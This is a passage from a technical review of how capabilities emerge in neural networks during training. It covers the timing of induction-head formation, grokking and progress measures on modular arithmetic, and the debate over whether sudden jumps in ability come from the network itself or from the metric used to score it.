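No model trained on the artificial text formed induction heads when reliability was 0.1, regardless of frequency. Reliability in CC100 averages only 0.07 over 64 tokens, yet models trained on it with a 64-token context did form them. This is probably because natural repetition is uneven. Names and technical terms may repeat very reliably while common words hardly do, and a model can learn to copy from the reliable cases. In the artificial text, every token had the same repetition rates, and Aoyama and colleagues say it is an open question whether that is a sensible imitation of language. The frontier shows how frequency and reliability trade off, but developers could not use it as a threshold for a real training set.

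Other features of the data matter mainly near the frontier. Aoyama and colleagues designed artificial languages that varied in whether each word affected the next, whether words fell into categories that behave alike, and how unequal the word frequencies were. When the frequency and reliability of repetition were both 0.9, induction heads formed in every language in which words affected the next word. At 0.1 and 0.3, they formed only in the language that also had categories and Zipfian word frequencies. Unequal word frequencies, which let Chan's networks copy and memorize at once, therefore also helped induction heads form when repetition was scarce.

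The results of that experiment are less clear for languages in which words do not affect each other. The prefix-matching score never detected induction heads in models trained on these languages. Other measures, including how highly the model ranked the right token in a recall task, indicated that induction heads did form when repetition was high. Aoyama and colleagues couldn't explain the disagreement and suggest that these models may copy by a different mechanism.

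### Predicting the time from batch size and context length

A model updates its weights once per training step, after reading a batch of B sequences that are each C tokens long. Aoyama and colleagues found that these two settings largely determine when induction heads form. They plotted the best prefix-matching score in each model over training, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and took the bend between the initial flat part and the rise as the formation time. For 35 models, the number of steps to formation, U, was approximately

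U = 575,000 / (B^0.369 × C^0.616)

For a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 16^0.369 is about 2.8 and 1,024^0.616 is about 71.5, so the equation predicts that induction heads form after about 2,900 steps. At 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens per step, that is about 47 million tokens. Across three seeds, they formed after about 3,200 steps on average, so the prediction is 10% too early.

The equation is less accurate in other settings. Aoyama and colleagues report three-seed averages for six combinations of batch size and context length. The equation's predictions are within about 10% for three of them, but about 20% too early for a batch size of 16 with a 64-token context, a third too early for 16 with 2,048, and almost 40% too late for 128 with 1,024. These settings were also among those used to fit the equation. In a fairer test, the team fitted it to 28 models at a time and predicted the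 remaining seven. It explained 77–93% of the variation in the logarithm of the formation time, which is good accuracy for times that differ by a factor of 25 but still allows errors as large as those above.

The equation resolves an apparent disagreement about whether large batches speed up the formation of induction heads. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before they form by about 23%, but increases the number of tokens by about 55% because each step contains twice as many. Doubling the context length reduces the steps by 35% and increases the tokens by about 30%. Earlier studies reported formation after 64 million to 3 billion tokens, and differences in batch size and context length can account for much of that range.

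Model size made no measurable difference, which fits the 2022 finding that small and large models go through the phase change in the same window of training. The models ranged from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but the evidence is weaker than that range suggests because all the models above 350 million parameters came from Pythia and share one batch size and one context length.

The equation also leaves out the learning rate, which was the same in all the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves. Its constants should not be taken as universal either. In the first version of the study, Aoyama and colleagues used U = T/√(BC) and gave T as 750,000 in one place and about 500,000 in another. With those values, that formula predicts 5,900 and 3,900 steps for the worked example.

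The equation leaves out the amount of repetition because, in this study, it affected how strong the heads became rather than when they started to form. The team selected passages of natural text to vary the share that contained a repeated pair of tokens. When fewer passages contained a repeat, the prefix-matching score began to rise at the same time, but rose more slowly and ended lower. A researcher who dates formation by a fixed threshold, as Howe does, would conclude that these heads formed later. Below some level of repetition, the score never rose. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads, and over 95% of passages that short contain no repeated pair.

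### Longer sequences and repeated examples

In Aoyama's equation, induction heads form sooner when contexts are longer. But Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found that longer sequences delay the learning of sparse attention, in which a head concentrates on a few positions. Both heads of the induction circuit attend this way.

One study started with a task in which the network sees T random vectors and the right answer depends on only one of them. An untrained head spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of what it reads. Longer sequences therefore give the network a weaker signal to learn from. In a simplified model, the time before the loss starts to fall sharply was proportional to T√d/n, where d is the number of dimensions of each vector and n is the number of times the relevant vector appears. Doubling the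 number of appearances therefore cancels the effect of doubling the sequence length. The two effects also cancelled in a two-layer transformer, though doubling the length there increased the delay by about 74% instead of 100%.

The team then trained transformers on a recall task that an induction head can solve. The network sees a list of token pairs, such as "X B" and "Z Y", followed by the first half of one pair, and has to produce the second half. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as (number of pairs)^2.25 × (vocabulary size)^0.79, so doubling the number of pairs made learning take nearly five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the exponent on the number of pairs is so high because the network has to learn two sparse attention patterns together. An analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer, cited in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer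 and colleagues, 2026), gives some theoretical support for a steep dependence on sequence length. In that analysis, one stage of learning takes time proportional to the length and another takes time proportional to its square.

This result differs from Aoyama's because a longer list in the recall task adds distractors, but the network still gets only one answer to learn from. A language model learns to predict every token, so a longer context adds training signal, along with more repeats and distractors. The extra signal and repeats should eventually matter less, while finding the right token keeps getting harder. In the 2026 version of their study, Aoyama and colleagues saw later formation at some of the longest contexts, up to 4,096 tokens. They offer this tradeoff as a plausible explanation but don't know whether the reversal is systematic. If it is, their equation will predict formation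 too early for models with very long contexts.

The findings on vocabulary also seem to conflict. Having many rare characters encouraged copying in Chan's experiments, but a larger vocabulary slowed it in the recall task. Chan's networks could memorize labels instead of copying them, and a large number of characters made memorizing harder. In the recall task the answer is in the context, so a larger vocabulary mostly gives the network more to learn.

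Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition sped up learning even when they tested the network on lists without repetition. Repeating the relevant pair within a list made learning up to four times as fast. Asking about the same two tokens more often across the training set made it up to twice as fast. But with too much repetition, the network learned to choose the most common answer in the list, which works when the relevant pair appears several times but fails when each pair appears once. Chan and colleagues had prevented this shortcut by repeating a second character.

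*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a preprint, reports a similar benefit from repetition in language models. Its method traces a head's development back to individual training samples. The samples that most sped up the formation of induction heads were highly repetitive, and were mainly LaTeX (a language for typesetting scientific documents) and XML (a format that wraps data in repeated tags). Synthetic text modelled on these samples also made the heads form sooner in models of several sizes. The heads developed as training tokens accumulated, rather than because of any small set of samples, and the influential samples mostly changed how fast this happened.

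### What a developer can predict before training

Induction heads are nearly certain to form in a transformer trained on ordinary text with a context of at least a few hundred tokens. Comparing the repetition in two training sets also gives some idea of which will produce stronger heads. For example, text in the Pile repeats more often and more reliably than text in the other three sets in the table, but nobody has shown how many training steps this difference saves.

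The equation uses batch size and context length to estimate when induction heads form. For Pythia, which trains on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts formation at about step 410, or 860 million tokens. Howe found almost no induction in Pythia at step 512 and nearly complete copying at the next checkpoint he examined, so the prediction is probably at least 20% too early. It is still accurate enough to help a developer choose when to save checkpoints more often, for example every few steps between steps 200 and 1,000.

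The equation gives the same formation time for every seed. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six combinations with three seeds each, and the standard deviation across seeds ranged from about 2% to 16% of the formation time, though three seeds are too few to measure this spread well. Forecasting a particular run more precisely requires measurements from inside the network during training.

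## Grokking and the first progress measures (2022–2023)

The first studies to track a circuit growing inside a network before the network's behaviour changed used tasks much smaller than language modelling. On these tasks, a network can train for thousands of steps without visible improvement and then start getting almost every answer right.

### Late generalization on small tables

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations. Each table gives the result of one operation, such as addition or division, for every pair of numbers. They trained the network on some of the entries and tested it on the rest. Each number appears as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes just before 6, and the network can learn about the numbers only from the equations that contain them.

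In the best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97, where counting returns to 0 after 96. The network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking. The test loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, which engineers usually take as a sign of overfitting and a reason to stop training.

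The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. When networks trained on 25–30% of a table for combining permutations of five objects, each 1% reduction in training data increased the number of steps they needed to generalize by 40–50%. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose roughly together. For some operations, the networks never generalized, even with 95% of the table.

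Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, reduced the data needed to generalize more than any other change to the training settings, to less than half of what most of them required. The team left it out of the million-step run to show how late in training generalization can begin.

Researchers soon found grokking in deep networks other than transformers, although some had suspected it was peculiar to transformers, as *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks, by controlling the size of the weights.

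### Hidden progress on sparse parity

During a long plateau in the loss, a network might be searching at random until it finds the solution, or it might be getting steadily closer without the loss showing it. A measurement inside the network could give advance warning only in the second case. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested these possibilities on a task called sparse parity.

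Each input in this task is a string of n values, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k values matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. Finding two of the three relevant values doesn't improve accuracy, because their product matches the answer exactly half the time. Accuracy therefore can't be used to detect this partial progress. In almost all the architectures that Barak and colleagues tried, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly.

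Two observations count against random search. Random search would sometimes finish early by chance, but none of a million training runs did. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different data also finished at similar times. In this task, then, the initial weights largely determined when the network would succeed, though its behaviour did not show this until much later.

Barak and colleagues traced the progress to the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each weight's next change. They analysed it using Fourier coefficients, which here are correlations between a function of the input and the product of a chosen set of input values. For a simple neuron, the gradient on a relevant value's weight is a coefficient for a set of k − 1 values, while the gradient on an irrelevant value's weight is a coefficient for a set of k + 1. Coefficients for smaller sets tend to be larger,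 so the gradient separates relevant values from irrelevant ones from the first step. They called this difference in size a Fourier gap. In the case they could analyse fully, the gap is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), which is tiny for long inputs, but training gradually amplifies the relevant weights.

They also showed why such gradual growth can end in a sudden drop in error. In an idealized network that multiplies k sums together, the gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights. If k = 3 and these weights start out equal, each grows at a rate equal to its own square. A weight growing this way would reach infinity in a finite time, taking half of that time to double and 90% of it to grow tenfold. Barak and colleagues proved that this kind of network spends nearly all of its training with an error of at least 49%.

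They introduced the term "progress measure". Their main example was the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, which rose gradually while loss and accuracy were flat and behaved differently in networks trained on noise. The Fourier gap also tended to grow during training, although their theory does not explain why. When they limited the number of training examples, the networks grokked, which suggested that grokking might involve hidden progress too.

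### How a transformer adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) took a different approach to finding progress measures. They first worked out the circuit in a network that had already grokked, then used this to define measures for earlier in training.

The main network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It learned addition modulo 113, training with weight decay on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers and using the whole training set at every step. It generalized after about 10,000 steps.

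The finished network turns addition into rotation around a circle, using a few frequencies w_k = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. For each frequency, it does the following:

1. The embedding converts a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, w_k(a+b). If θ is the angle for a and φ the angle for b, the identities are cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ and sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ.
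3. The output matrices compute cos(w_k(a+b−c)) for every possible answer c, using the identity cos(w_k(a+b))cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b))sin(w_k c).

The logit for c is a weighted sum of the results from step 3 over all the frequencies the network uses. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the correct answer gets the highest logit.

A smaller case can be worked by hand. Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, with a single frequency of 2π/5, or 72° for each unit. The number 3 sits at 216°, where the cosine is −0.809 and the sine is −0.588. The number 4 sits at 288°, where they are 0.309 and −0.951. Step 2 gives

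cos(7 × 72°) = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sin(7 × 72°) = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

These are the coordinates of 144°, which is where the number 2 sits. Step 3 then gives each possible answer the score cos(2π(7 − c)/5):

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 − c | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score is at c = 2, which is correct because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The method needs no separate step for subtracting 5, because angles wrap around at 360°.

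One frequency is enough modulo 5, but modulo 113 it leaves the correct answer barely ahead of some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores gives it about 0.01 and the correct answer 2. The main network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

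### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies, to the network's weights. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113. The embedding had substantial components at only six of them, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. Attention patterns and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as the input numbers changed.

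They then checked that the network computes the quantities in the proposed algorithm. The matrix that converts neuron activations to logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. The neurons' activity along these directions matched cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)), which explained 93–98% of the variance. Most neurons responded to a single frequency. In 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

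The ablations are the most important evidence, because periodic weights could still be a by-product of some other method. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits increased the loss considerably. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the test loss by 70%, from an already tiny 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27 nats, higher than the 4.73 that guessing evenly among 113 answers would give.

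Four more networks, trained with different seeds, used the same algorithm, but each had a different set of three or four key frequencies. The team also found the algorithm in every network it trained with weight decay that generalized correctly, including those with two layers or a different modulus. Few circuits have evidence this complete. It was possible here because researchers knew a mathematical description of modular addition that happened to fit the network, and because they could test the network on every possible input.

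### Restricted and excluded loss

The key frequencies gave Nanda and colleagues a way to separate the generalizing circuit from whatever else the network does. They defined two progress measures, both of which use the logits that a checkpoint produces:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing every frequency except the key ones. It falls when the generalizing circuit has become good enough to solve the task alone.
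- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. A network that has memorized its training data spreads this information over many frequencies, so the removal hardly affects it. The excluded loss rises once the network depends on the generalizing circuit for answers that it had previously memorized.

These measures divide the main run into three phases:

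| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network shifts from memorized answers to computed ones, while its training and test losses hardly change. A behavioural test would therefore not detect the growing circuit for 8,000 steps. The sum of the squared weights also falls during this phase, which suggests that weight decay drives the shift.

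The test loss stays high during circuit formation because the memorizing components are still active. They were never trained on the test pairs, and their wrong output on these pairs is strong enough to mask the correct answer from the growing circuit. The test loss drops when weight decay removes these components, so the sudden improvement in behaviour comes mostly from cleanup. The two phases overlap somewhat, because the restricted loss continues to fall during cleanup, which means the circuit is still improving.

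Hidden growth of this kind requires a network that can memorize its training data. Nanda and colleagues showed this by training a two-layer attention-only transformer to predict repeated sequences of random tokens. The network grokked when it trained repeatedly on only 512 sequences. When every training sequence was new, the training and test losses fell sharply together as induction heads formed. A circuit can therefore form abruptly without a memorized solution to remove, and cleanup can't explain the induction-head phase change in language models that see most of their text only once.

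### Competition between circuits

Weight decay shrinks every part of a network, yet the memorizing components disappear while the generalizing circuit survives. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that the generalizing circuit survives because it is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits from weights of the same total size.

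Training with weight decay minimizes

loss on the training data + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. A network that already gets every training example right can still reduce the first term by making its correct logits larger, but this normally takes larger weights, which increase the second term. If two circuits both give the right answers, the network can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking follows if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorizes first because that is faster, and then shifts its weight to the circuit that costs less.

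Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough to produce grokking in a simulation with two lookup tables, one that answered everything correctly and one that was correct only on the training data. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed. The simulation grokked when the memorizing table needed weights twice as large for the same logits, which makes the penalty four times as large. When the generalizing table was the less efficient one, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally fast to learn, the test loss fell at the same time as the training loss. This shows that the explanation is coherent, but the simulation starts with both circuits in place, whereas real networks have to build them.

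The theory also predicts how the balance between memorizing and generalizing circuits depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit must store every additional example, so it should need larger weights as the training set grows. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so it should need no change. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Since this size depends only on their relative efficiency, the strength of weight decay should not affect it.

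Varma and colleagues compared the circuits by training some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and others on so much data that nearly all their output came from the trigonometric algorithm. As predicted, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits when the dataset grew, and the generalizing ones didn't. Efficiency varied considerably between seeds, perhaps because some sets of key frequencies can produce the same logits with smaller weights than others.

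Varma and colleagues also predicted *ungrokking*, in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. They trained networks on the full table for addition modulo 113 until the networks answered everything correctly, then continued on small subsets. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. This threshold was almost the same whatever the strength of weight decay, and most of the other tasks they tried gave similar results. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new data, but here the team added no new data, and ordinary forgetting would give no reason to expect a sharp threshold that doesn't depend on weight decay.

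*Semi-grokking*, in which a network generalizes late and only partly, is weaker evidence for the theory. The theory allows it near the critical size, where the circuits are evenly matched, but also allows one circuit to dominate there. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six showed clear semi-grokking when training ended. One semi-grokked network finished at 83% test accuracy. Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalizing fully, and the team guessed that many of the semi-grokked ones would have done the same with more training. If so, semi-grokking may be a slow stage of ordinary grokking instead of a stable balance between the circuits.

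A single critical dataset size is also too simple a description. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, whereas networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with 800–1,000. The balance therefore depends on which circuits a network has already found, as well as on the data.

Nanda found that networks trained with a modulus of 53 did not generalize at the usual weight decay but did at five times that strength. This may still be consistent with the claim that weight decay doesn't affect the critical size. Stronger weight decay also speeds up grokking, so the networks trained at the usual strength may only have needed more time.

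A more serious problem is that Power's million-step run grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and speculate that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that the size of the initial weights also matters, because very large weights let a network memorize quickly but take a long time to shrink. Varma and colleagues consider this compatible with their theory and one of several possible reasons for slow generalization. They don't know what makes generalization slow in modular addition, so their theory can explain why the network switches to the generalizing circuit but can't predict when it will.

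### Measures derived from the finished network

Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive progress measures by analysing a mechanism at the end of training, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues dated the three phases this way, so the 8,000 steps of circuit formation would not have given anyone watching the run advance warning. At step 1,400, nobody knew which five frequencies to remove, or that the network would use frequencies at all.

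Someone who already knows the algorithm can get around part of this problem. Nanda and colleagues mention that calculating the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value gives broadly similar curves, without the need to know the key frequencies. Varma and colleagues say that a network usually ends up with the frequencies that happened to be strongest in its initial weights. A researcher could therefore monitor a new run on modular addition while it trains. The prefix-matching score for induction heads can likewise be reused, because Olsson and colleagues derived it from a known circuit that other language models also form.

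Even on a familiar task, the measures don't predict when behaviour will change. All five of Nanda's runs with the main settings finished memorizing at around step 1,400, but their circuits formed and their test loss dropped at different times. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no threshold for either measure that predicts when the drop will happen. They also didn't measure false alarms systematically. Their closest evidence is encouraging but comes from a single run without weight decay, which never generalized and whose excluded loss never rose.

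Unfamiliar capabilities are harder still, because this kind of measure can be built only after a network has learned the capability and someone has worked out how the network does it. Nanda and colleagues did a great deal of manual work to build one for a single small network on a single task, and they concluded that larger models would require automated analysis or task-independent measures. Barak's measure of how far the weights have moved requires no knowledge of the finished circuit, and later researchers looked for other signals with this advantage. But such measures can show at most that something is changing, not which capability is about to appear.

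## Whether the jump lies in the network or in the measurement (2023–2026)

In networks trained on modular addition, the circuit grows for thousands of steps before the test loss drops, so a sudden change in behaviour doesn't require a sudden change inside the network. Some researchers argue that many sudden changes in behaviour come from the metric used to score it. If they are right, a better metric would be enough to predict when a capability will appear. If the network itself changes over a short period of training, its earlier behaviour can't be extrapolated, and any warning has to come from measuring something inside the network.

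### How an all-or-nothing score creates a jump

The dispute began over model size, not training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps in ability come from the choice of metric.

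Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For an answer of 20 tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1.2% |
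| 0.85 | 0.16 | 3 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 35.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 81.8% |

As the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the expected number of mistakes in a 20-token answer falls steadily from four to one. Exact match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, rises from about 1% to about 36%, with most of the rise between 0.90 and 0.95. Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model that gets 1.2% of answers entirely right will score zero on a 50-question test more than half the time, so it appears to lack the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in a real answer aren't independent, but their formula reproduces the shape of the published curves.

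They tested the argument on four sizes of GPT-3, across which the ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly. When they rescored the same answers by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept exact match but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which others had catalogued emergent abilities, over 92% of these abilities appeared under either exact match or a metric that gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the right option gets the highest probability. Finally, they produced new "emergent abilities" in image networks, for example by counting a network as successful only if it classified several images in a row correctly.

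This is a strong case against reading a jump in a benchmark score as a jump in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that models never change suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that part of their BIG-Bench analysis counted an ability as emergent only above a very strict threshold. For safety, the all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the one that matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a model that writes nearly correct harmful code can become much more dangerous through a small improvement. A smooth metric would help people anticipate this, but the jump in what the model can do would still be real.

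### From model size to training time

The arithmetic holds whatever makes p rise, so it applies equally well to successive checkpoints of a single model. The evidence is harder to extend to checkpoints, because the two largest GPT-3 models in the test came from separate training runs and differ in size by a factor of 26. Checkpoints all come from one network, and researchers can save them as often as they like and look inside each one.

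*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluated checkpoints with the kind of continuous scores that sceptics recommend. On two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, it replaced accuracy with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score, which measures the error in the predicted probabilities. Under both, performance stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. Continuous scoring therefore doesn't always remove the bend in the curve. But the bend might simply come from models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, which they have to do before their knowledge can improve their scores.

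A continuous score such as probability can also make steady growth look like a jump. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and the logit of the right one starts 4 below the other's and rises steadily until it is 4 above. The probability of the right token goes from 2% to 98%, but about four fifths of that change happens in the middle half of the period.

These objections apply less to the induction-head phase change than to a jump in a benchmark score, because the phase change appears in the average loss and in the heads' attention patterns. Still, the best evidence would combine a sudden change inside a network with an intervention showing that the capability depends on that change.

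### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, provide such a combination for grammar. They trained BERT, a transformer that predicts the 15% of tokens hidden in a passage from all the others. Some heads in a trained BERT specialize in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", and another to its verb, "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialization syntactic attention structure.

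To measure it, they found the best attention head for each type of grammatical relation and guessed that a word's grammatical partner was whichever word exchanged the most attention with it. The score is the share of correct guesses. To test grammatical behaviour, they used BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model passes a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

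The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps in every run. The attention score rose sharply at the start of this window and then levelled off, while the loss kept falling. Accuracy on BLiMP began to rise later in the window, so the structure came before the behaviour in all three seeds.

Both scores are all-or-nothing for each item, the kind of metric sceptics warn about. Chen and colleagues report that the transitions remained when they used continuous metrics and when they plotted the results against the size of the weights instead of training steps. The steep fall in the loss doesn't need to be checked with a continuous metric, because the loss is already continuous.

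They then intervened during training by adding a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words:

| Syntactic attention | Loss after 100,000 steps | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Networks penalized throughout showed no clear jump in either attention or grammar. When the team shifted the time the structure formed, the jump in grammar still came after it. Like the smeared-key experiment, this is much better evidence than the order of events alone.

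Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical capabilities. The penalized networks still got 67% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing, with standard errors of 2 to 3 percentage points across three seeds. The team also reports that these networks eventually learned to represent some of the grammar in other ways. More of the structure also does not mean better grammar. Rewarding it made the loss considerably worse without improving BLiMP, and the attention score did not correlate with capability across 25 public BERT models that differ only in their seed. The timing of the score's jump is therefore informative for monitoring, unlike its final level.

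The last row of the table suggests that syntactic attention competes with something else the network could learn. When the team penalized it, the loss curve had a separate early bend at about 6,000 steps, as the network found an alternative strategy. Removing the penalty before that bend made the grammatical structure appear sooner and more strongly, although the small improvement in loss was no longer significant after longer training. If the team removed it well after the bend, the jump never happened. Removing it *during* the bend produced the worst models on every measure, so changing the settings may do the most harm while a network is reorganizing.

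Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the abruptness might disappear with a better architecture or optimizer settings. If so, the jump would still be in the network rather than the metric, but it would result from one way of training, not from learning grammar in general.

### Giving an earlier checkpoint the attention it lacks

In a June 2026 preprint, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues did a similar test on language models without retraining them. They used ten seeds of each of the public Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They gave every model a few short prompts in which it had to repeat a string it had just seen, finish a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out whether a sentence would mention John or Mary next.

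A capability counted as present from the first saved checkpoint at which the right token was the model's most likely prediction. On the string-repetition prompt, all ten seeds succeeded at the two largest sizes, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds of the same size. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

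Baherwani and colleagues then asked what had changed between those two checkpoints. They recorded where each head attended at the later checkpoint, ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, and forced one head at a time to use its later attention weights. Everything else in the earlier network stayed the same, including what the head copied from each position. They then transferred the patterns of the 16 heads that most raised the probability of the right token, all together, and recovered most of the gap. Transferring fewer patterns recovered less, so the change was spread over several heads. In the string-repetition task, two of them had become recognizable as a previous-token head and a copying head.

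The earlier network could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right positions. The heads' output-value operation was largely ready, but their query-key operation was not. The choice of metric probably doesn't explain this result, because the intervention changes what the model computes but not the metric.

However, the team chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt that they used to measure recovery, which favours a large effect. Late in training, the Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a head that took 800 steps to learn its pattern would seem to have learned it instantly. The timing and the selected heads also differ from prompt to prompt, so a sharp change on one prompt does not establish a sharp change in a general ability to copy. For the string-repetition task in the 410-million-parameter models, two prompts shared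 on average 23% of the heads selected for either, against 5% expected by chance, and in one seed only 7%.

The method can't give advance warning because it requires the later checkpoint to identify which patterns to transfer, but it does give a reason to watch attention patterns.

### Sparse patterns and long contexts

Nobody knows exactly where a head should attend in ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on two artificial tasks where the correct positions are known.

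In one task, the network receives S random bits and must produce S new ones. Each new bit depends on s of the old bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. With S = 16 and s = 3, the loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus, and at each step the network suddenly learned a single output bit. In one case that was examined closely, two attention heads stopped spreading their attention evenly and focused on the right inputs when the loss dropped.

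The difficulty of the task depended on the number of input bits and the share of them that affected each output. With 8 bits, the network could learn any version of the task. With 16, learning was hardest when each output depended on about half of the bits. With 32, the network almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them. One possible reason is the number of combinations of bits an output could depend on. There are 560 ways to pick 3 bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to pick 8.

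The other task is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step. Each cell's next value depends only on the current values of that cell and its two neighbours, so the attention pattern is simple however long the row is. But longer rows produced longer plateaus and turned a smooth loss curve into an abrupt one. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the team nudged every attention head towards the relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every length, and the network could learn the 512-cell version too.

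This agrees with Zucchet's finding that longer sequences delay sparse attention, and it adds that the same algorithm can appear gradually or suddenly depending on how hard it is to find where to look. Suddenness is then a matter of degree. However, both tasks use patterns tied to fixed positions, whereas induction heads must find their target by its content. Baherwani and colleagues caution that such heads may behave differently, and that their Pythia results cover only elementary abilities in models under a billion parameters.

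### How averages hide jumps

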